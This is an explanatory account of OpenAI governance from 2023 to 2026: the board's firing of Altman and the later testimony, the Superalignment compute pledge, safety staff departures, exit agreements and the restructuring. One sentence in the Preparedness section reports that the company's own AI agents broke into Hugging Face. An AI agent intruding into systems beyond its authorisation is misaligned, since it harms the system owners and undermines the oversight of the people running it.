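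Toner's remark is consistent with the Charter, but acting on it would have had a serious flaw. If OpenAI had collapsed, most of its researchers would apparently have continued the same work at Microsoft, an ordinary shareholder-owned company with no Charter and no nonprofit above it. The board would have kept its principles but lost all influence over the technology. This is the pressure to give in that Weiss describes, and Microsoft had already offered the researchers jobs.

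Sutskever testified that on the Saturday or Sunday the directors also discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He didn't know which side had approached the other first. Anthropic co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call and expressed excitement but also raised practical difficulties. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. None of the other directors opposed it, and he recalled Toner as the most supportive. The talks ended almost at once because of obstacles Anthropic had raised, though he could not say what they were.

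The proposed merger with Anthropic resembled the help that OpenAI's Charter promised to a safety-conscious rival about to reach AGI first, though nobody had established that Anthropic was in that position. Microsoft could also have vetoed the merger, if Dario Amodei's account of its 2019 contract with OpenAI is right and the veto clause was still in force.

### What each side said in 2024

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. The firm found a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old directors. It concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". According to the summary, the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. Altman returned to the board, which also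 added three new directors.

WilmerHale's conclusion doesn't settle whether the dismissal was wise, because a board may dismiss a chief executive for conduct that doesn't oblige it to. Outsiders also can't examine the firm's reasoning. The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the firm had produced no written report, which surprised many employees and executives. Altman recalled that the new directors had received oral briefings, but a person involved disputed this. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers but was too removed from the process to judge it.

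In an essay in The Economist in May 2024, Toner and McCauley argued that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves under the pressure of profit, and that governments must regulate them. Soon afterwards, Toner said in a podcast interview that Altman had withheld information from the board about the release of ChatGPT and about his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund. She said he had also given directors "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" at the company. According to Toner, two executives had shown the board screenshots and reported what they called psychological abuse.

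Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist, rejecting the former directors' claims and relying on the WilmerHale review. Taylor repeated the review's finding that the dismissal had nothing to do with product safety.

The two sides contradict each other less than they seem to. According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that the board had not judged any product to be unsafe. Toner complained that the board could not rely on what the chief executive told it about safety procedures. Part-time directors learn about models and tests mostly from executives, so a chief executive who misleads them prevents them from overseeing safety, even if every product is harmless. In 2024, the public had only Toner's word against a summary written by the company on whether Altman had misled the board.

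### The evidence under oath

Musk's lawsuit, which he lost in May 2026, put several of the people involved under oath. Their testimony deserves more weight than an interview because perjury is a crime and the other side's lawyers can cross-examine them. Witnesses can still forget, or testify to things they only heard from others.

The second problem is serious in Sutskever's testimony. He had first-hand knowledge of some things, and said Altman had told him and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. But much of the memo came from Murati. When OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, went through the memo allegation by allegation, Sutskever said he had not spoken to most of the people he named as witnesses because "It didn't occur to me". Murati was also his source for the claim that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. She was relaying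 a conversation with Lightcap, and Sutskever didn't ask Lightcap about it.

At first, the allegation most closely related to safety held up no better than the others. Sutskever had written that Altman lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior company lawyer, thought about the DSB, the internal board that reviews models before release. The case concerned GPT-4 Turbo. Two years later Sutskever admitted that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

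In a video deposition that jurors saw in May 2026, Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, according to Futurism. She witnessed what he said, but whether he lied or misunderstood the lawyers depends on what he knew. Even a misunderstanding would be awkward for OpenAI, because in June 2023 Altman had described reviews by an internal safety board to senators who asked how the company tested its models.

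Bloomberg Government reported that Murati also testified that Altman "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth. The same article has her recalling Musk "creating chaos" among top executives. "Musk" is probably a slip for "Altman", because Murati joined OpenAI in 2018, the year Musk left the board, and Sutskever's memo uses the phrase about Altman.

Toner testified by video that there was "no one single cause" for Altman's firing. She described a pattern of behaviour related to "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, Associated Press). According to Courthouse News, she also said in her deposition that safety was "deeply related" to the original nonprofit mission and had become less of a priority as the for-profit company grew. McCauley voiced similar concerns.

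On 12 May 2026, under questioning by Musk's lawyer, Altman disagreed with the witnesses who had described him as dishonest and said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." This sworn denial was general and does not settle what he told Murati about the safety review.

Most of these witnesses have something at stake. Sutskever and Murati both run AI companies that may compete with OpenAI. When he testified, Sutskever also still held a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees. His criticism of Altman went against that financial interest, which makes it more believable. He also said the old board's process was "rushed" because its members were "inexperienced" in board matters. That criticism suited OpenAI's case, but it is still credible because he was one of those members.

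The other large body of evidence is journalism, above all Farrow and Marantz's New Yorker investigation, which includes memos by Sutskever and Dario Amodei. The reporters describe the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Farrow said they had interviewed more than 100 people and obtained over 200 pages of documents connected with one of Altman's close colleagues, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*.

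The memos show what these colleagues wrote at the time, which is better evidence than memories recovered years later, but they don't show that what the colleagues wrote was true. The memo, the former directors' statements and the magazine's account of the memo are not three separate confirmations, because their accounts of 2023 all rely on material that Murati collected. Amodei's notes are more independent because they concern an earlier period and a different dispute.

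### How reporters told the story

In the first days, most prominent coverage treated the dismissal as a corporate upheaval. On the day of the firing, SiliconANGLE published *AI coup* (2023), and Bloomberg called the event a "Silicon Valley Boardroom Coup" against an "AI Champion". The Associated Press story by O'Brien (2023) introduced Altman as the man who had "catapulted ChatGPT to global fame", and Fortune published it at a web address containing the words "rogue board". Reuters ran a headline about ChatGPT losing "its best fundraiser". By Sunday Wired was explaining how OpenAI's "bizarre structure" had given four people the power to fire Altman, and on Tuesday The Economist called the governance "weird".

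"Coup" was an odd word for the firing, because a coup is an illegitimate seizure of power and the directors had used a power that the bylaws gave them. OpenAI and Microsoft had both cited that power earlier that year as a reason for trust.

Some reporters looked for a safety story. The Information reported that employees had disagreed about AI safety before the dismissal. In The Atlantic, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel described a company divided between people keen to sell products and people afraid of what they were building, and quoted a 2019 email in which Altman wrote of "tribes". On 22 November Reuters reported that researchers had warned the board about a breakthrough in a project called Q*, which could reportedly do school-level mathematics. These reporters treated safety mainly as a possible motive for the directors. Few reporters asked whether the board had learned something about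 OpenAI's precautions that outsiders ought to know. They had little to go on, because the board gave no reasons and both Lightcap and Shear denied a dispute over safety.

Officials and customers also had other concerns. Over 100 of OpenAI's business customers contacted Anthropic, according to The Information, presumably because they worried that OpenAI might collapse. In December, Britain's competition regulator began looking into Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI. Time named Altman its CEO of the Year, partly because of how he had returned.

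The story began to change that same month, when the Washington Post reported that complaints about Altman's allegedly abusive behaviour had been a major factor in the board's decision. In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal published a detailed reconstruction by Keach Hagey. Sutskever later confirmed under oath that he had waited for a board on which Altman's friends were no longer a majority, but he corrected the claim that he had expected employees to cheer, saying he had expected them not to "feel strongly either way".

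By 2026 the debate had moved from the board's competence to Altman's honesty. The New Yorker ran a headline questioning whether he could be trusted, according to *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026), a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) described Musk's lawyers using testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) presented the former directors' criticism of Altman's integrity as a matter of leadership style, alongside complaints about Musk's temper.

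Safety was still usually a secondary theme, partly because the judge had ruled existential risk outside the trial's scope and Musk's lawyers gained more from calling Altman a liar than from debating testing. Courthouse News was an exception and concentrated on what the former directors said about safety. A dozen or so articles are not a systematic survey, and editors choose headlines to attract readers, but the change in coverage is fairly clear. Reporters had first written about a reckless board, and two and a half years later they were writing about a chief executive whose colleagues didn't believe him.

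### Did the control fail, or did the directors?

One reading is that the crisis showed the board had never had effective control over Altman. It could not dismiss him while his friends had a majority, and when it finally did, staff and investors reversed the decision within five days. The pressure from Microsoft and from staff with equity dated back to 2019, and a more tactful dismissal would not have removed it.

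The other reading blames the directors for discrediting a nonprofit board's control over an AI company, which a more careful board could have used. They gave a single unexplained phrase as their reason for dismissing Altman. As far as Sutskever knows, they had not questioned the people named in their own evidence. They gave their largest investor a minute's warning and appointed an interim chief executive who sided with Altman within two days. After that, anyone proposing that a nonprofit board should restrain an AI company had to explain why it wouldn't fail as OpenAI's had.

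Some of these mistakes were hard to avoid. Interviewing the witnesses or briefing Microsoft would probably have alerted Altman, and Sutskever believed that Altman would then have stopped the process. Secrecy made the vote possible, but it also left the board without allies the next morning. The directors also had trouble publishing their reasons afterward. Their best evidence came from Murati, who by Sunday was working for Altman's return, so publishing it would have exposed a source who might no longer stand by them.

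Much of what the board withheld in 2023 has since come out, some of it under oath. Altman is still chief executive, and by the time of the trial investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion. The people with leverage over the board evidently tolerate the allegations, which is some evidence that an explanation in 2023 would not have been enough. But the disclosures came after Altman had won, when nobody was offering an alternative leader. A detailed statement on the first day, when staff were confused and some might have been persuadable, could have had more effect.

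The board's silence seems to explain its bad press better than it explains its defeat. If the board had given examples of the conduct that led it to fire Altman, reporters would have had less reason to write about a coup, but Microsoft and Thrive would still have wanted him back, and employees would still have had shares to sell.

The board's legal power still won the directors an investigation, kept Altman off the board for almost four months, and let one of them stay on. But firing Altman was the decision most likely to unite everyone against them. Delaying a product for more testing would have put much less of other people's money at risk, so their defeat over Altman is weak evidence about whether a board could have forced such a delay. Later directors knew, though, that most of the directors who fired Altman had lost their seats.

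## The 2024 departures, the exit agreements and the disputed computing pledge

Four months before the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI set up the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. To show how seriously it took the team's work, the company promised it a large amount of computing power. Sutskever never went back to work at OpenAI after Altman's reinstatement. In May 2024 both men resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Within days, news outlets reported that OpenAI had not kept its promise of computing power and had been making departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it.

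### The pledge of July 2023

In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), Leike and Sutskever wrote that nobody knew how to control an AI system much smarter than people. Companies train today's models partly on human judgments of their output, and that method fails once people can no longer tell good output from bad. Leike and Sutskever gave themselves four years to solve this problem. They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research (work on making AI do what people intend) about as well as a person, and then run it on a vast scale.

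OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The promise covered only the compute (processing power) that OpenAI had obtained by July 2023, however much it bought later. If, to use invented figures, it had secured 100 units by then and went on to use 1,000 units over the four years, the pledge would come to 20 units, or 2% of what it used. A reader who took the pledge to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's computing would expect 200 units.

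Many people read the pledge as a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power. The South China Morning Post reported that the mission would use that share. Leike himself left out the qualifier when he wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

A promise works as a costly signal only if someone can tell when the company breaks it. OpenAI did not publish how much computing power it had secured or how it divided that power among its teams, so outsiders could not check whether it kept its pledge, and insiders were little better off. One person familiar with the team told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and nearly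 everything in the fourth.

### What the team received

Kahn's report appeared in Fortune on 21 May 2024, four days after Leike explained his resignation. Half a dozen people familiar with the team said it had never received anything close to 20% of OpenAI's July 2023 computing power. The company budgeted computing power every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity, called "flex" compute, between budgets. The sources said the company's leaders routinely turned down the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

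The sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after the board crisis, when the team lost Sutskever, the only member with enough standing to win arguments over resources. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning. If so, the crisis explains less of the failure, and OpenAI was neglecting the pledge while the press was still reporting it as news.

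According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team got even less, around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. Tech Brew's summary doesn't make clear what the percentage is a share of. If it is a share of everything OpenAI was using at the time, it is weaker evidence of a broken pledge than it seems, because the company in the invented example above would also have devoted only 2% while fully keeping its promise.

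OpenAI had not yet broken the wording of its promise when it dissolved the team. Using the 20% evenly over four years would have meant about 4% in the first ten months, and OpenAI has until July 2027 to use the rest. The refused requests are more damaging. A company that meant to provide the full amount would have had little reason to keep turning down a team so far below it, unless it had a schedule for catching up. Kahn's sources knew of no such schedule. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing held back its more ambitious ideas.

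### OpenAI's answer

On 22 July 2024 five senators wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety promises: Democrats Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch and Mark Warner, and independent Angus King. In the letter, posted on Schatz's Senate site, they asked what OpenAI was doing to dedicate 20% of its computing to safety research or, if it wasn't doing so, what percentage it was dedicating. They gave the company until 13 August to answer, according to CDO Magazine. OpenAI replied to the senators by letter.

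Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July. He wrote that OpenAI would keep its promise on safety research, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. He also wrote that OpenAI had meant the promise from the start to cover safety work by any team in the company. He didn't say how much OpenAI had spent.

The 2023 announcement partly supports Kwon. In it, Leike and Sutskever called the new team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute". OpenAI never explicitly promised the whole 20% to the Superalignment team, but it announced the team and the computing power in the same sentence, and most readers connected them.

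Kwon's other change is harder to defend. In 2023 OpenAI pledged the computing power for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and described its work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as additional. In his letter Kwon described a commitment to "AI safety" in general. Under that description OpenAI could count routine testing of its products, which it would have had to do anyway, towards the 20%.

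### Who left, and the reasons they gave

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, quit in April 2024. He told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" and its ability to handle AGI responsibly. Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May. On 17 May Leike explained his own on X, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggling for computing power. Goldman (2024) reported that he ended by urging OpenAI's staff to change its culture and telling them that he was counting on them. The same day Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved his team of about 25 people.

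Leike soon joined Anthropic, a rival that stood to benefit if OpenAI looked careless. But Kahn's sources, not all of whom were in the same position, supported Leike's account of the computing shortage.

Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and agreed that OpenAI had to keep raising its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". They favoured rigorous testing of models under development over theories about how to control future ones. Many serious researchers share that preference, and it may explain why the team lost out. But if OpenAI had stopped believing in the approach it announced in 2023, it could have withdrawn the pledge and said why. Two months later Kwon told the senators that the pledge stood.

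Others left for reasons that had little to do with safety, or at least didn't mention it. The table lists what each person said in public.

| Person | Left | Public reason |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, governance researcher | April 2024 | Safety: no longer trusted the leadership with AGI |
| Jan Leike, co-head of Superalignment | May 2024 | Safety: products had come first |
| Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist | May 2024 | Cited no dispute over safety |
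| John Schulman, co-founder | August 2024 | To concentrate on alignment research at Anthropic; said OpenAI had supported such work |
| Mira Murati, chief technology officer | September 2024 | Wanted time for her own exploration |
| Miles Brundage, adviser on AGI readiness | October 2024 | Wanted more independence and freedom to publish |
| Brad Lightcap, former chief operating officer | August 2026 | To start a company; expressed confidence in OpenAI |

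Only two of the seven blamed OpenAI's handling of safety. The Argentine news site Infobae makes a similar distinction and notes that Sutskever went on to found Safe Superintelligence, which says it will build safe superintelligence before it sells anything. Founding that company suggests what he thought of OpenAI's priorities, but he didn't state that view when he left. Brundage didn't accuse OpenAI of recklessness either, though he wrote that neither it nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI.

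The claim that about half of OpenAI's safety researchers left in 2024 comes from Kokotajlo. In an interview with Fortune (2024), published on 26 August, he estimated that about 16 remained of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety. He had left four months earlier, so he must have relied partly on former colleagues. He also chose whom to count and apparently left out people who worked on the safety of existing products, so the figure doesn't mean that OpenAI lost half of everyone who worked on safety.

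The estimate holds up fairly well within those limits. Besides Sutskever and Leike, Fortune named eight researchers who had left, including Schulman. Kokotajlo himself brings the total to eleven, compared with the fourteen or so departures his estimate implies. Nobody published a comparable figure for OpenAI's other research groups, though, so it is hard to know how much of the loss was specific to safety and how much was ordinary turnover in a field where rivals were paying a great deal for experienced people.

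### The teams that followed

When OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, it moved the researchers into its wider research organisation. *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* (Holmes, The Information) presented both the case for this and the reasons to doubt it. Researchers who work beside the people building a model can influence it early, while an isolated group may write papers that nobody uses. But researchers working alongside model builders also answer to managers whose main job is to improve the models, and they may find it harder to object.

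OpenAI has made much the same argument for later changes. It disbanded the AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI, when Brundage left in October 2024. Early in 2026 it disbanded the Mission Alignment team and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". The loss to safety was probably small. According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI described the team as "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand its mission, so it was not testing models or designing safeguards.

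The Preparedness team, which mattered more, assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophic harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, and worked out how to contain the danger. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the company's own agents had broken into Hugging Face. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said, adding that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

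The two accounts differ less than the headlines did. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), nobody disputes that OpenAI gave each subject to senior staff in existing teams. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story. The Next Web, Constantin's outlet, admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, and the Indian outlet ETV Bharat, which published *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), appears to have rewritten an earlier headline about a shutdown. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* referred to staff cuts, but Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had come from Anthropic in February to run the team, stayed at OpenAI to work on AI systems that improve themselves, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle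 IA ribelli*.

Whether OpenAI "disbanded" the team therefore depends partly on what the word means. Constantin worries that no single team now assesses all of a model's risks together. A model that is slightly too capable in several areas might pass each specialist's review and still be dangerous, because someone could combine those abilities in one attack. Jain could catch that if the specialists report to her in enough detail. According to CTech, OpenAI says the change builds safety more deeply into development and is not a retreat from it. The board's Safety and Security Committee survived the reorganisation and has the power to halt a release, but it depends on somebody to tell it when a model is dangerous.

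Several senior safety staff left in the same weeks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reported in July that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving and that OpenAI had put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, a research executive. Achiam followed, as did Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, after less than a year. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, also left in July. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cited a source who described the wider run of executive exits, including the chief revenue officer's, as an overdue clearing-out of underperformers. None of the four safety staff appears to have publicly accused OpenAI as Leike did. Bakalar had argued that ethics should be everyone's responsibility rather than one person's, which Infobae rightly does not read as an attack on Altman.

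These departures are weaker evidence than the 2024 resignations, when people gave up valuable positions and said why. Rivals lose staff over safety too. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said neither company was acting responsibly.

### How the exit agreements worked

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that vests, or becomes theirs, over a period of service. Most people think of vested equity as pay already earned, and for an early employee of a company growing this fast, it could be worth more than years of salary.

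According to Kahn, departing OpenAI employees who refused to sign the exit agreement would forfeit their vested equity. Those who signed accepted a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company, and could lose the equity if they broke the clause or admitted that it existed.

In an ordinary severance deal, the company offers extra money in return for silence, and an employee who turns it down is no worse off. OpenAI was asking people to agree to silence to keep equity they already had. It also had a less visible form of pressure, because shares in a private company are hard to sell and OpenAI's staff mostly sold theirs in rounds that the company organised. A former employee could keep all their equity and still be unable to turn it into cash if OpenAI left them out of the next sale.

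After Vox reported the terms in May 2024, Altman wrote that he was "genuinely embarrassed" and had not known about the provision. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and offered to fix the agreement of any former employee who was worried about it.

On 22 May Kelsey Piper published company documents in Vox that made it harder to believe Altman had not known about the threat to departing employees' equity. In April 2023 Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that holds that equity, which gave OpenAI wide power to take equity back or block its sale. Kwon had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep vested units, and Lightcap had signed a non-disparagement agreement. A chief executive may sign long incorporation papers without reading every clause, so Altman could have been telling the truth about what he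 knew. But Kwon's letter stated the threat plainly, so OpenAI's senior management as a whole can hardly have been unaware of it.

OpenAI then wrote to former employees, releasing them from the clause and confirming that it would not cancel vested equity. The one exception was for people with mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them (NDTV reported the same exception in Kwon's letter to the senators). The senators had also asked whether OpenAI would drop other provisions it could use to punish people, such as by keeping critics out of share sales. Kwon did not answer that question and repeated that the company had never cancelled anyone's equity.

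### The open letter and the complaint

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and know far more about their systems' dangers than they are required to disclose. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

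They asked the companies for four things:

- to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish it by withholding vested pay;
- to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a qualified independent body;
- to support open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed.

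OpenAI had conceded most of the first demand two weeks earlier. The second and fourth would matter more to somebody still on the payroll.

In July the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to give up their right to whistleblower rewards. This accusation differed from Vox's in that, if it was true, OpenAI may have broken the law as well as treated its staff badly, because an SEC rule forbids companies from obstructing people who want to report possible securities violations. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make such disclosures.

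The five senators wrote to Altman within days of the Post's story, and Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024) links the two. On 1 August Charles Grassley, a Republican who has campaigned for whistleblowers for decades, sent his own letter. He wrote, according to the copy on Longterm Wiki, that the agreements "may be stifling your employees from making protected disclosures to government regulators". Grassley (2024) also brought up the company's habit of policing its own safety. No senator had asked at the hearing a year earlier what OpenAI's staff were free to say.

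### How much silence the agreements bought

Outsiders tend to be mildly reassured when a laboratory's former staff don't criticize it. OpenAI's exit agreements made that silence nearly useless as evidence while keeping outsiders unaware of this.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Five safety researchers leave a laboratory and none of them criticises it. An outsider began by thinking it equally likely that the laboratory neglects safety and that it doesn't. She assumes that each researcher would speak out with a probability of 50% if it did, and 5% if it didn't, independently of the others. The chance of five silences is then 0.5⁵ = 3.1% in a negligent laboratory and 0.95⁵ = 77.4% in a careful one, so she concludes that the chance of neglect is

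3.1 / (3.1 + 77.4) ≈ 4%

Now suppose the researchers have signed agreements that cut those probabilities to 10% and 1%. Five silences have a chance of 0.9⁵ = 59.0% in the negligent laboratory and 0.99⁵ = 95.1% in the careful one, and the correct conclusion is

59.0 / (59.0 + 95.1) ≈ 38%

An outsider who didn't know about the exit agreements would be roughly ten times too confident that the laboratory was safe. Outsiders normally didn't know, because a clause in the agreements forbade people to mention it.

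The exit agreements didn't silence everyone. Kokotajlo refused to sign, risking about $2 million of equity, which he ultimately kept. Leike posted his criticism before OpenAI released anyone from the agreements, so either he hadn't signed or he accepted the risk. Half a dozen people talked to Kahn. The agreements probably delayed the main accusations of spring 2024 by weeks at most.

The exit agreements had more effect on people who had left earlier. Jacob Hilton, a researcher who left OpenAI in early 2023, wrote after the company released him from his agreement that he had signed it only to avoid losing his vested equity. He had kept quiet for over a year, and he signed the open letter within two weeks of being released. Former employees later filed a court brief against the company's restructuring. Altman's assurance that OpenAI never clawed anything back matters little, because nobody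 could know in 2023 that the threat was empty. Someone with $2 million at stake who thinks there is a 10% chance of losing it faces an expected loss of $200,000 for posting a criticism.

The agreements also discouraged people from speaking under their own names. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs, their equity or both, and readers can't easily judge the motives of an anonymous source. Even after OpenAI removed the clause, six of the thirteen people who signed the open letter in June withheld their names, including all four who still worked there.

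## The for-profit restructuring and its first year, 2024–2026

In May 2024, OpenAI released former employees from non-disparagement agreements. That December, it proposed removing its business from the nonprofit's control, and some of those former employees later filed a court brief opposing the change. The plan would have ended the nonprofit governance that Altman described at the start of his 2023 Senate testimony.

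### The plan of December 2024

Press reports of the restructuring plan led Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, to open a review on 9 October 2024, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI is a Delaware charity, and the state's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

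On 27 December, OpenAI (2024) described the plan and wrote that its board wanted to choose the structure that best served the mission in the long run, make the nonprofit self-sustaining, and equip the nonprofit and for-profit arms to do their parts. The capped-profit company would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares and OpenAI's mission as its stated public benefit. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would own shares in it and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science.

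This would have changed who could hold the company to its purpose. If a PBC's directors balance profit and public purpose badly, only shareholders can sue. The attorneys general would still have supervised the charity, but they would have had very little to oversee once it no longer ran the company.

OpenAI didn't mention the profit cap in its December 2024 plan. Fortune (2024) inferred from OpenAI's talk of a more traditional structure that any limit on investors' returns would likely change, and the following May OpenAI said explicitly that it would remove the cap. Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI two months before it announced the plan, saw "red flags" in it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He asked how the company would distribute voting rights, and worried that a well-funded nonprofit on the side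 would leave the public benefit corporation free to turn into a "normal company".

OpenAI also faced a deadline it had accepted when raising money. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*, the $6.6 billion it raised in late 2024 would become debt unless the company converted to a more conventional business.

### The campaign against it

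Opponents appealed to the two attorneys general who could block the plan, Jennings in Delaware and Rob Bonta in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, published in April 2025, urged the attorneys general to use their powers while they still had them. The campaigners wanted OpenAI to explain how the restructuring would help it develop AGI safely, and why safeguards that Altman had presented to Congress as important in 2023 had become obstacles in 2024.

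A separate group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta on 9 April. They accused OpenAI of failing to protect charitable assets and of violating its tax exemption. They asked him to block the restructuring, have the nonprofit's assets properly valued, and give those assets to charities independent of OpenAI.

Two days later, twelve former employees asked the federal court hearing Elon Musk's lawsuit to accept their brief. They called the nonprofit's control a "fundamental safeguard" against OpenAI straying from its purpose and a crucial part of its strategy for attracting talent. In a declaration, one of them, Todor Markov, called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about how much he knew of the exit agreements. The incorporation papers that Altman signed in 2023 make it plausible that he lied, but do not prove it.

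In California, a private person needs the attorney general's permission to sue on a charity's behalf. On 15 April, Bonta's office refused to give it to Musk, whose rival company xAI stood to gain from OpenAI's troubles.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI gave up the central part of its plan and announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Jennings's office attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. OpenAI describes it as its board's own decision, made after talks that included both offices. These accounts are compatible, but the attorneys general probably had the most influence, because only they could have stopped the transaction.

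### OpenAI's letter to California

OpenAI answered the petition ten days after its change of course, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). Its lawyers began by repeating its 2019 argument that it needed investors to pay for computing power. GPT-3, released in 2020, used over 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier. Competition had since grown. Musk's xAI had raised more than $12 billion, Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion in 2025, and Google had committed $75 billion. The lawyers argued that if OpenAI fell behind, AGI would end up with companies that had no charitable mission.

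The lawyers also said GPT-3 cost billions of dollars to develop. That is hard to believe, because the largest investment OpenAI had announced by then was Microsoft's $1 billion.

On this account, the capped structure had become an obstacle because investors and staff couldn't easily understand the stake it offered them. Many potential investors had declined to join recent rounds, and those who did invest had insisted that the structure change. This answers the campaigners' question about what changed between 2023 and 2024. OpenAI had also narrowed its own options. It could have told the attorneys general in 2025 that the money depended on restructuring only because it had accepted money on those terms in 2024.

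OpenAI promised that the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, could remove them at any time, and would have to consent to a sale or a change of mission. Its lawyers said it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control over its core work. That was correct by 15 May, but OpenAI had changed its plan after the petitioners made the claim. When they wrote on 9 April, the published plan said that the PBC would run and control the business.

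The lawyers' argument about the assets was stronger. They wrote that when the nonprofit transferred property to the capped-profit company in 2019, it received a stake of fair market value in return, based on an independent valuation, so its main assets were now its interests in that company, which nobody had diverted. They also argued that a charity may own a profitable business, citing the Mozilla Foundation, which controls the maker of the Firefox browser. The comparison is only partial, because the Mozilla Foundation owns its company outright and has no outside investors.

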